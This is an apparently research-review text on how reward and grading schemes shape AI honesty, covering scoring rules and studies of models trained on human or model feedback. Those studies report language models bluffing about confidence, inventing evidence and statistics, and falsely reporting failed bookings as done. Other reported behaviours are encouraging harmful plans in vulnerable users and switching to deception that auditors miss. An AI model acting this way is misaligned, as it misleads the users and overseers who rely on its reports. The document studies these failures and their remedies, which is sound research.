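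A simulated customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, gave 10,000 training comparisons for each of three advice tasks. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the customer bought a product that failed to meet the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. When a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both.

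They then ran a study with 200 people, who each used a chatbot trained with one of the two methods.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one gave better advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. The participants were real people who made their own choices, but they chose questions from a short menu and the chatbot's answers were written in advance. The training feedback for both chatbots came from the simulated customer.

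Hindsight also reveals more about some decisions than others. In the study, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have lost any of its rating. Similarly, a reviewer who watches how approved programs perform won't discover that a rejected one would have worked.

The deterrence condition applies here too, with p as the chance that a flaw becomes visible before the grader decides. Suppose the coding reviewer waits a month and withholds the reward of 1 from any program whose bugs have appeared by then. With no further penalty, L is 0, so a false report raises the agent's expected reward unless every bug appears in time. If the reviewer also deducts 1 for a visible bug, a false report no longer raises expected reward once at least half of the broken programs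 fail within the month.

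## Paying for accurate confidence, and reputation as a restraint

Besides penalising programs that fail, a developer can ask the agent, before anyone knows the outcome, how likely a program is to work, then score the answer when the outcome becomes visible. The score should be a proper scoring rule, like the penalty for influence ratings in the section on auditing, so that the agent scores best on average by answering honestly. A widely used example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails.

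Suppose the agent believes that a program will work with probability 0.7. If it says 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, an agent that believes p and reports r expects a penalty of

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

As with the audit penalty, only the first term depends on the report. The difference must be squared because, if the penalty were the absolute difference, the agent in the example would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 0.7 and only 0.3 by saying 1, so it would exaggerate its confidence.

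Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function G, where G(p) is the expected score of an honest agent with belief p. For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1 − p). If an agent reports r, its expected score is a linear function of its belief, and the graph of that function is the tangent line to G at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so no report can earn an agent with belief p more than G(p), which it gets by reporting p.

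A scoring rule depends on the outcome as well as the report, so, unlike the convex grade p², it works without the agent committing to a reporting policy. Under the Brier score, an agent that claims certain success for a broken program receives a penalty of 1, whatever the grader believes.

Researchers have trained language models with rewards of this kind. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives an unsure model an incentive to guess. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the developers subtract the Brier penalty from that reward. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². A model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

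Some proper scoring rules, when combined with a reward for correctness, can favor deliberately wrong answers. The logarithmic score imposes a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so the penalty has no upper limit. A model that honestly reports an even chance of being right would lose 0.69 on average, more than the 0.5 it would gain on average for correctness. It would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which carries no penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the bounded Brier score instead.

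In this kind of training the developers have an answer key, and the stated confidence affects nothing except the score.

### When the same report also wins approval

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who care what people do with their forecasts. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the local weather forecaster reports a low chance of rain, and rent a banquet hall if the reported chance is high. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees an honest forecast. When the true chance is just below the mayor's threshold, a small exaggeration barely lowers the forecaster's expected score but moves the ceremony to the hall.

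The coding agent is in the same position if its reviewer uses the stated probability to decide on approval. Suppose the reviewer breaks even on a program with a 0.6 chance of working, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent, in units of the Brier penalty. If the reviewer approves every report of at least 0.6, an agent that believes the chance is 0.5 can report 0.6, which raises its expected penalty by 0.01 but gains it 0.04. Every agent with a belief of at least 0.4 will win approval. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reviewer approves 60 percent of jobs when it should approve 40 percent, and loses a quarter of what it could have gained by approving only the right ones.

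Boutilier proposes subtracting the agent's interest in the decision from its payment. With a charge of 0.04 for every approval, the agent's net reward is just the Brier score, so it reports honestly. The reviewer doesn't have to reveal its threshold in advance, as long as it makes the right deduction after deciding. He proves that a payment rule guarantees honesty only if it is a proper score minus exactly this interest.

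The reviewer therefore has to know what approval is worth to the agent. If the reviewer charges 0.03 for approval, agents still gain 0.01 from it after the charge, and they exaggerate their confidence by up to 0.1 to get it. If the reviewer charges 0.05, agents whose confidence is up to 0.1 above the threshold understate it to avoid approval. Boutilier shows that when the reviewer knows the agent's interest to within δ, the agent can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. These misreports do limited damage because they change decisions only near the threshold, where a wrong decision does the reviewer little harm.

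A developer who controls the whole reward can get the same effect by not rewarding approval. The problem is harder for a reviewer who receives an agent that someone else has trained to value approval.

### A higher bar that sorts agents perfectly

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a reviewer in this position. The score is fixed, and the reviewer can choose only how the chance of approval depends on the probability the agent states. The agent knows this rule when it reports.

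One option is to make the chance of approval equal to the stated probability. If approval is worth 0.04, an agent gains by raising its report until the marginal penalty, 2(r − p), reaches 0.04, so it reports 0.02 too much. Nearly every agent exaggerates by the same amount, and the reviewer could subtract it. But the decisions are poor, because a program with a 0.3 chance of working wins approval 32 percent of the time. The reviewer wants perfect sorting, which means approving every program above 0.6 and none below it. Lovén and Tarkoma call a rule affine if its graph is a straight line, and they prove that whenever some rule can sort perfectly, the best rule is never affine. Any rule that sorts perfectly, however, gives some agents a reason to misreport.

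Even so, the reviewer can predict how agents will misreport and set a higher bar to allow for it. An agent at the break-even point, with a belief of 0.6, should find that the penalty for reaching the bar exactly cancels the value of approval:

(bar − 0.6)² = 0.04

This gives a bar of 0.8.

| Agent's belief | Cost of reporting 0.8 | Agent's report | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.50 | No |
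| 0.59 | 0.044 | 0.59 | No |
| 0.61 | 0.036 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.90 | – | 0.90 | Yes |

Agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8 exaggerate to reach the approval threshold, and the others report honestly. The reviewer approves exactly the programs it would have approved if it could see the agents' beliefs. It also has no reason to abandon the rule once the reports arrive, because every report of 0.8 or more comes from an agent whose program is worth approving, and every report below 0.6 is honest. The reviewer who announced a stricter threshold in the section on commitment did have a reason to abandon it.

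Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar works for every strictly proper score, meaning one that any misreport lowers in expectation. With the logarithmic score, the bar in this example is about 0.73. The reviewer doesn't need to know how common each belief is, whereas the agent's best policy in the persuasion models depended on the prior. But the reviewer does need to know the relative weights that training gave to approval and accuracy. If approval is really worth 0.09, a bar of 0.8 lets through agents with beliefs as low as 0.5. If it is worth only 0.01, agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7 gain too little from approval to raise their reports to the bar, and the reviewer wrongly rejects them.

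The method also fails if approval is worth too much. The highest possible bar is 1, and an agent with a belief of 0.6 expects to lose 0.16 by reporting 1. If approval is worth more than that, some agents below 0.6 will claim certainty. A developer who gives a reward of 1 for approval would therefore have to multiply the Brier penalty by at least 6.25. Alternatively, the reviewer can approve only some claims of certainty. If approval is worth 0.25, approving 64 percent of these claims reduces its expected value to 0.16. This also keeps out the agents below 0.6, but it rejects 36 percent of the good programs. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because a claim of certainty that turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty.

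The exaggerated reports do no harm if the reviewer uses them only to decide on approval, but they may mislead other readers. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who acts on a triage score that was also used to authorise the system producing it. Such a reader can't recover the true belief, because all agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8 report 0.8. If beliefs are evenly spread, programs with a reported probability of exactly 0.8 work only 70 percent of the time. A charge on approval would make the reports honest, but it wouldn't improve the reviewer's decisions when a suitable bar exists.

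### How steeply approval must rise

A sharp approval threshold can be hard to implement, for instance when several reviewers apply slightly different standards. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the chance of approval can instead rise gradually, if it rises steeply enough just below the threshold.

Suppose it rises in a straight line with slope Λ and reaches 1 at a report of 0.8. An agent on this slope gains 0.04Λ per unit by raising its report, and the penalty grows at a rate of 2(r − p). It therefore stops at

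r = p + 0.02Λ

unless it reaches 0.8 first. To bring agents with beliefs just above 0.6 all the way to 0.8, the reviewer needs 0.02Λ to be at least 0.2, so Λ must be at least 10. This is the critical slope. At that slope, the chance of approval is zero up to a report of 0.7 and rises by ten percentage points for each extra 0.01 of stated confidence. A group of reviewers produces this rule if each job goes to a random member and their bars are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.8.

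If the bars are spread between 0.6 and 0.8, the slope is only 5. An agent with a belief of 0.65 reports 0.75 and wins approval 75 percent of the time, when it should always win. An agent with a belief of 0.58 should never win approval, but it reports 0.68 and wins 40 percent of the time. The reviewer's loss is proportional to the cube of the slope's shortfall from the critical value, so halving a small shortfall reduces the loss to about an eighth.

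For the Brier score, the critical slope is 2 divided by the largest exaggeration, which is 0.2 here, giving a slope of 10. Making approval less valuable therefore reduces the exaggeration but requires a steeper rule. With approval worth 0.01, the bar falls to 0.7 and the critical slope rises to 20. For the logarithmic score with approval worth 0.04, the critical slope is about 16.6.

Lovén and Tarkoma consider a single decision and leave repeated interactions to later work. They suggest that an overseer who can credibly threaten to withdraw an agent's autonomy might restore some honesty. But the overseer must first notice the exaggeration, and if the agent exaggerates half as much, the overseer needs to see about four times as many outcomes to detect it.

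### An agent restrained only by future trust

If an agent overstates its confidence, most users can only stop using it, not fine it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study how much the threat of losing users restrains an agent. Their agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds.

In the version used for the experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. The user can do the task alone, which always succeeds and costs 0.5, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.1. Delegating is better for the user if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. It sees whether the task is easy or hard and reports high or low confidence. A high-ability agent finds 80 percent of tasks easy, and a low-ability agent finds 20 percent easy.

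The user doesn't know the agent's ability, or whether the agent is honest (always reports the truth) or strategic (maximises its fees). The user starts with probabilities for the agent's ability and type, and updates both by Bayes' rule. There are two rounds, and only after delegating the task does the user learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

Arghal and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of this game has honest reporting in either round, setting aside cases where the report makes no difference to the agent's pay. In the second and final round, the agent no longer needs a good reputation, so it reports high confidence whenever that wins the fee. In the first round, if the user believed that every agent reported honestly, the user would assume that any task reported with high confidence was easy and would attribute a failure to bad luck, since 15 percent of easy tasks fail. An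 agent with a hard task could then bluff without harming its reputation for honesty.

The agent bluffs more when bluffing would do less damage to its reputation. The table below follows from their model, assuming strategic agents always report high confidence. It shows the user's estimate of the chance that a task will succeed when the agent reports high confidence, in the current round and the next.

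| Region | Belief that agent is honest, able | Now | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Fragile | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Exposed | 0.85, 0.025 | 0.602 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

In the robust region, the agent's reputation is so good that the user still delegates after a failure. Reputation therefore doesn't restrain the agent, which loses nothing by bluffing and does so on every hard task.

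In the fragile region, one failure ends the user's trust. Bluffing on a hard task earns a fee now but has an 85 percent chance of losing the next one, so the agent always bluffs if it values the current fee at more than 0.85 times the next. In the exposed region, a high report loses the agent the user's trust even if the agent succeeds, because an honest agent of low ability would rarely have an easy task to report. The agent then always bluffs only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

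A more patient agent in either region bluffs on some hard tasks and admits others. If it never bluffed, the user would forgive failures, so bluffing would be profitable. If it always bluffed, failing a delegated task would cost it too much. In the fragile example, if the next fee matters three times as much as the current one, the paper's formulas imply that the agent bluffs on about 65 percent of hard tasks. An admission suggests that the agent is honest but also that it has low ability, and at this rate of bluffing the two effects balance, leaving the user indifferent about trusting it next time. After an admission, the user trusts the agent 48 percent of the time, which makes bluffing and admitting equally profitable. Making the agent somewhat more patient changes how often the user trusts it after an admission, but not how often it bluffs.

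An agent might also report low confidence on an easy task, because the user learns nothing about the tasks they reject. Arghal and colleagues show that this can happen in equilibrium only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. They also show that an agent that does this bluffs on some hard tasks too.

### A language model that knows its odds

A model that overstates its confidence may be bad at judging its own ability. To rule this out, Arghal and colleagues told OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b its exact chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15, and asked which of the two numbers it would report. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, asking 20 times per combination for each kind of task, about 4,000 times in all.

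The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks and 98 percent of easy ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 combinations. The next table compares its bluffing rate with the equilibrium.

| Region | 5% weight on first round | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
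| Fragile, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

In the fragile region, the model came close to the equilibrium average when it had reason to be patient. It also bluffed more once the weight on the first round passed 46 percent, where theory predicts constant bluffing. But it behaved much the same in the robust region, where it could have bluffed every time without losing the user's trust.

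The researchers also asked the model what it expected to earn from each report, and the answers explain much of the difference. Where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68 percent on average. In the robust region, it expected to earn less than half of the next fee, although that fee was guaranteed. When the model's own estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95 percent of the time, so a model that understood its user better would have bluffed more.

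The incentive came from the prompt, which limits what the 56 percent can show. The researchers told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its total payoff. They didn't tell it to bluff, but the role they gave it allowed bluffing. The experiment shows that the model can find and use the incentive when asked to pursue it, but not that it would bluff without such a role, or that a model trained on fees or user engagement would learn to bluff.

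The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. With four other prompts that described the same game, the model bluffed on 62 to 86 percent of hard tasks. Asking it to state how it thought the user would respond changed which features of the game it reacted to. The model misreported in the same direction under all five prompts.

### The same incentive on real questions

Arghal and colleagues then had the model estimate its own chance of being correct. They asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions, once on their own and once as part of the game. Each time, it gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The results cover 1,088 pairs of responses to 478 questions.

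| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Share of answers correct | 73% | 67% |
| Overconfidence | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Extra confidence when right | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Correct when confidence is at least 0.9 | 87% | 74% |

The model was overconfident even without an incentive, and the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which is more useful to a user than the average confidence, fell by half. In 56 percent of its reports during the game, the model stated a confidence of exactly 1.

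Only about a third of the increase in overconfidence came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from less accurate answers, which the incentive to exaggerate doesn't explain. The researchers tried a shorter prompt, one with no limit on response length, and one without the instruction to reason about the user. Accuracy fell by a similar amount each time, and they couldn't identify the cause. The smaller gap between right and wrong answers is therefore stronger evidence of exaggeration than the doubled overconfidence. This test also told the model that it was strategic.

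### What bluffing costs the user

Suppose a strategic agent faces 100 tasks, half of them easy, and bluffs at the rates measured with known odds. It reports high confidence on about 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. Tasks with a high report then succeed 59.6 percent of the time, slightly below the break-even rate of 60 percent. A user who trusts the reports delegates all 77 tasks and ends up slightly worse off than without the agent. A user who knows how the agent reports delegates none of them, which avoids the small loss but gives up the 12.5 units that an honest agent would have provided over the 100 tasks.

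Arghal and colleagues make this calculation for the whole two-round game, with a mix of honest and strategic agents that matches the user's beliefs. They measure losses against what the user would gain from an agent that always reported honestly. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68 percent of that gain. Of this loss, 71 percent comes from information missing from the reports, which even a sophisticated user can't recover. A user who knows the agent's reporting rule and has the right beliefs about the mix of agents can recover the other 29 percent, but still loses about 48 percent of the gain from an honest agent.

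The unrecoverable share of the loss rises with trust, from 59 percent when the user gives the agent a 0.1 probability of being honest to 95 percent when that probability is 0.9. A user who knows the reporting rule can even do worse on average than one who believes every report. This happens when every agent is strategic, more than 73 percent have high ability, and the user who knows the rule underestimates their ability. If fewer than 64 percent of these strategic agents have high ability, the user who believes every report would be better off with no agent.

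These figures depend partly on assumed behaviour. The researchers measured only the model's first report and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. They also applied a high-ability agent's rates to low-ability agents. In a smaller test where they told the model it had low ability, its bluffing rate on hard tasks was 11 percentage points lower, so the calculation somewhat overstates the loss.

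All of these results use a simulated user that applies Bayes' rule exactly, never delegates just to learn about the agent, and always succeeds when it does the task itself. Real users also have doubts about their own work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports experiments in which people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own judgement. Confident people would turn down more bluffs than the simulated user does, but also more honest offers. People who doubt themselves would keep delegating after failures that would make the simulated user stop, which would give the agent less reason to avoid bluffing.

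## What trained language models do when rewarded for belief

The model that bluffed in *The Confidence Game* was prompted to act strategically. Researchers test whether a reward can produce misleading reports without such a prompt by training a model on a grader's judgement and comparing its behaviour before and after. One such experiment, from 2024, tested the trained models on human graders. Several others have used only language models as graders, which is cheaper but leaves open whether people would have reacted the same way.

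### Human graders who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

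Automated rewards stood in for human graders during training. For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the "general" one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because graders in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with human graders' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between the graders themselves.

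Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to grade the reading answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to grade the programs. Graders had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

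| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but graders approved wrong outputs about 60 percent more often. The false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (given as "percent" in the paper). With the task-specific reward, graders of the reading answers did worse than chance.

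Lack of effort doesn't explain the graders' extra mistakes. They used the full three minutes for reading answers in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of graders, depending on the setup. The programming result is the least certain, because it comes from ten graders and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

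The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. In one case it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the grader cited them as a reason for agreeing. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests graders thought of. In one comparison, its code passed every test the graders wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, compared with 58 percent for the earlier model's code.

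When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled graders far less often. This result fits the earlier diagram in which the agent's reward comes from hidden tests.

### An objection to the training setup

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code behind the experiment withheld much of the information the models needed. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that average about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals,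 it classified 88.6 percent of the shortened training passages as too short to answer the question.

In most cases, neither the agent nor its grader knew the state, so the agent could raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training, the model picked the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

The problem was smaller in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

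They also reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. In the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, to around the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose to about 70 percent as the reward increased.

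A third run used the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, though this result suggests that the choice of model or prompts also mattered.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, since real graders with little time can't check a long passage either and popular training software often cuts text short. They added that they had never prompted the language models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions and describes its training as standard.

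The rerun had no human graders and covered only one of the three setups, so it doesn't test the false-approval rates directly. Those rates are still evidence that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained against a grader that can't check its answers. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally let both the model and the reward model see the material.

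### Training on users' approval

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped lead a study of a different source of reward, the ratings users give a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model toward the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones.

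In one setting, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure, and they tend to give the chatbot a poor rating if it mentions it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rate it highly if it encourages them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

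Few real users would reward such advice. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding it and the rest preferring sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful plans in the vulnerable users and continued to advise the others well. It distinguished the two groups by what the conversation revealed about their character.

The average benefit of this targeting can be small. Suppose every user gives a rating of 1 for the advice they like and −1 for the other kind. If 2% of users are vulnerable, sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.96, and targeted advice earns 1. The average difference is only 0.04, but in conversations with vulnerable users it is 2 points, and a model that can recognise those conversations learns from the larger difference.

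Standard tests are likely to miss a change that affects few conversations. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in safety training data, up to 75 percent of the total, which improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings, which users would eventually have discovered, and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

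The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers' prompts determined how they reacted. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give such ratings. They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues, but Carroll and his co-authors have since questioned that study's training setup, which weakens its support. Paid graders should be harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will grade it.

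Training on users' ratings has since coincided with more sycophancy in a released model, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic replies also increased people's trust in the models. The study tested finished models, so it can't show how much of their sycophancy came from user ratings, but its results suggest why such ratings would reinforce it.

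### A prosecutor paid for a juror's belief

The closest experiment to the theory makes a grader's stated probability almost the whole reward. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays a prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror and states its probability of convicting after each of the prosecutor's three arguments. The prosecutor's reward is

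final probability − starting probability

plus a small bonus for using the right format. The prompt doesn't tell the prosecutor to mislead anyone. The researchers trained two versions, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100.

This is a linear grade, which removes the gain only if the juror starts from the true rate of guilt and reasons correctly about the prosecutor's policy. The juror was a fixed model, so it could not adapt as the prosecutor changed. Before training, a Qwen3-4B prosecutor raised a "stubborn" juror's probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.59 on average. After 100 training steps, the probability reached 0.96. The starting figure of 0.1 was an experimental setting, not the actual rate of guilt, so the evidence may have justified some of the increase. But the available evidence was the same before and after training, so the further rise came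 from how the prosecutor used it.

To see what had changed, the researchers had a language model check each game for 42 persuasion strategies. They classified 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies include inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence, and "belief coercion", which covers statements as mild as "I urge you to update your belief".

The prosecutor invented about one claim per game against the stubborn juror before training and more than six after. After training, nearly every game with this juror contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73 percent of games with a neutral juror who started at 0.5. The prosecutor also had more to gain against the stubborn juror, whose probability could rise by 0.9 instead of 0.5. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than a quarter, much less than the number of invented claims.

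This behavior carried over to tasks outside the training, in which the models played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models invented substantially more claims than before training, and Qwen3-8B invented more than twice as many.

Wei and colleagues then analysed 8,800 games to see which strategies went with a higher final probability, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and invented evidence had some of the strongest positive associations, though some acceptable strategies, such as logical argument, had positive associations too. The reward does not distinguish acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones, so training can reinforce whichever successful strategy the model finds first. These correlations don't prove that the false claims themselves persuaded the juror.

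### Fabrications the prosecutor failed to recognise

An invented claim may be a lie or a mistake. To tell which, Wei and colleagues collected false claims that the models had made before, during and after training, and asked each version of the model whether they were true. One case was the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where people had been reporting a ghost for weeks. The model playing the prosecutor had claimed that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, though nothing in the evidence showed this. The researchers either gave the model only the case and the evidence and asked about the claim, or interrupted the trial and had a judge demand a truthful answer.

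Later versions of the model accepted more claims from the same set as true. The models also made more errors when answering as the prosecutor. A prosecutor that accepts its own fabrication as true is not lying, so Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications came from both deception and failure to recognize false claims.

Training also made the inventions more obvious, in that any one version of the model rejected later claims more easily than earlier ones. Because this works against the decline in recognition, the two trends alone don't show that a fully trained prosecutor believes a larger share of its current inventions than an untrained one believes of its own.

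A further experiment suggests that difficulty recognising false evidence was not the main cause of the prosecutor's misconduct. The researchers kept the reward for persuading the juror and added a second one for telling true evidence from false. The model learned to do this almost perfectly when asked, but it still used about as many misaligned strategies per game as a model trained only on the juror's belief.

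### Which remedies reduced the misconduct

Wei and colleagues also tried describing the acceptable and misaligned strategies in the prompt, and giving the model examples of honest arguments to imitate before the main training. Some examples came from the model itself and others from GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers kept only games in which the auditing model found no misaligned strategy. They also tried lowering the reward by 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the auditor found.

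| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% | Before reward training |
| Guidance and the model's own examples | −19.2% | −27.2% | Before reward training |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini examples | −45.1% | −16.4% | Before reward training |
| Guidance and penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | After 200 steps |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% | After 200 steps |

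The percentages are changes in the number of misaligned strategies per game. Guidance and examples helped at first, but without a penalty the models returned to misaligned strategies soon after training on the juror's belief began. The models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini kept some of their advantage. In some games, the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument.

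The penalty had a more lasting effect because it changed the model's reward. If the auditor always notices a strategy, the prosecutor gains from using it only if it raises the juror's probability by more than 0.3. However, training for honesty also meant that the prosecutor's persuasiveness improved less. Its effect on the juror grew by about 27 percent in training with guidance and the penalty, compared with 76 percent when Qwen3-4B was trained on belief alone. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini examples raised the gain to 31 percent for Qwen3-4B and 48.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. These models then balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

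Most of the improvement came from less coercion. Invented and distorted evidence proved harder to remove, possibly in part because the penalty applies only once per game to each kind of strategy. A prosecutor that has already invented one claim can invent five more without increasing its penalty. If the penalty applied to each false claim instead, every additional one would increase it.

The same language model also acted as juror, imposed the penalties and measured the results. A prosecutor trained to avoid penalties could therefore switch to forms of misconduct that this model doesn't detect, and the switch would be measured as an improvement. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered the training data for their booking assistant. A separate auditor, ideally with some human checks, would give a better measure. The experiment also does not show whether real jurors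 would believe the prosecutor's inventions.

### Strategic persuasion between models

Training can also make a model more persuasive without a measured increase in false claims. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one language model argue for claims taken from existing collections of debates. A second model stated its position on each claim on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The first model received a larger reward the more the second moved toward its side.

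The larger models needed no special training to move the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1 moved it by an average of 0.23 points with a single message. With three rounds of discussion, DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27 points, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. These results describe prompted behaviour, because the models argued an assigned side with their weights unchanged.

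Cheng and You then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the receiver's change of position. Its average effect over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, but the effect of a single message stayed close to zero. The trained model also did better against two receivers it had not faced in training, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one grader.

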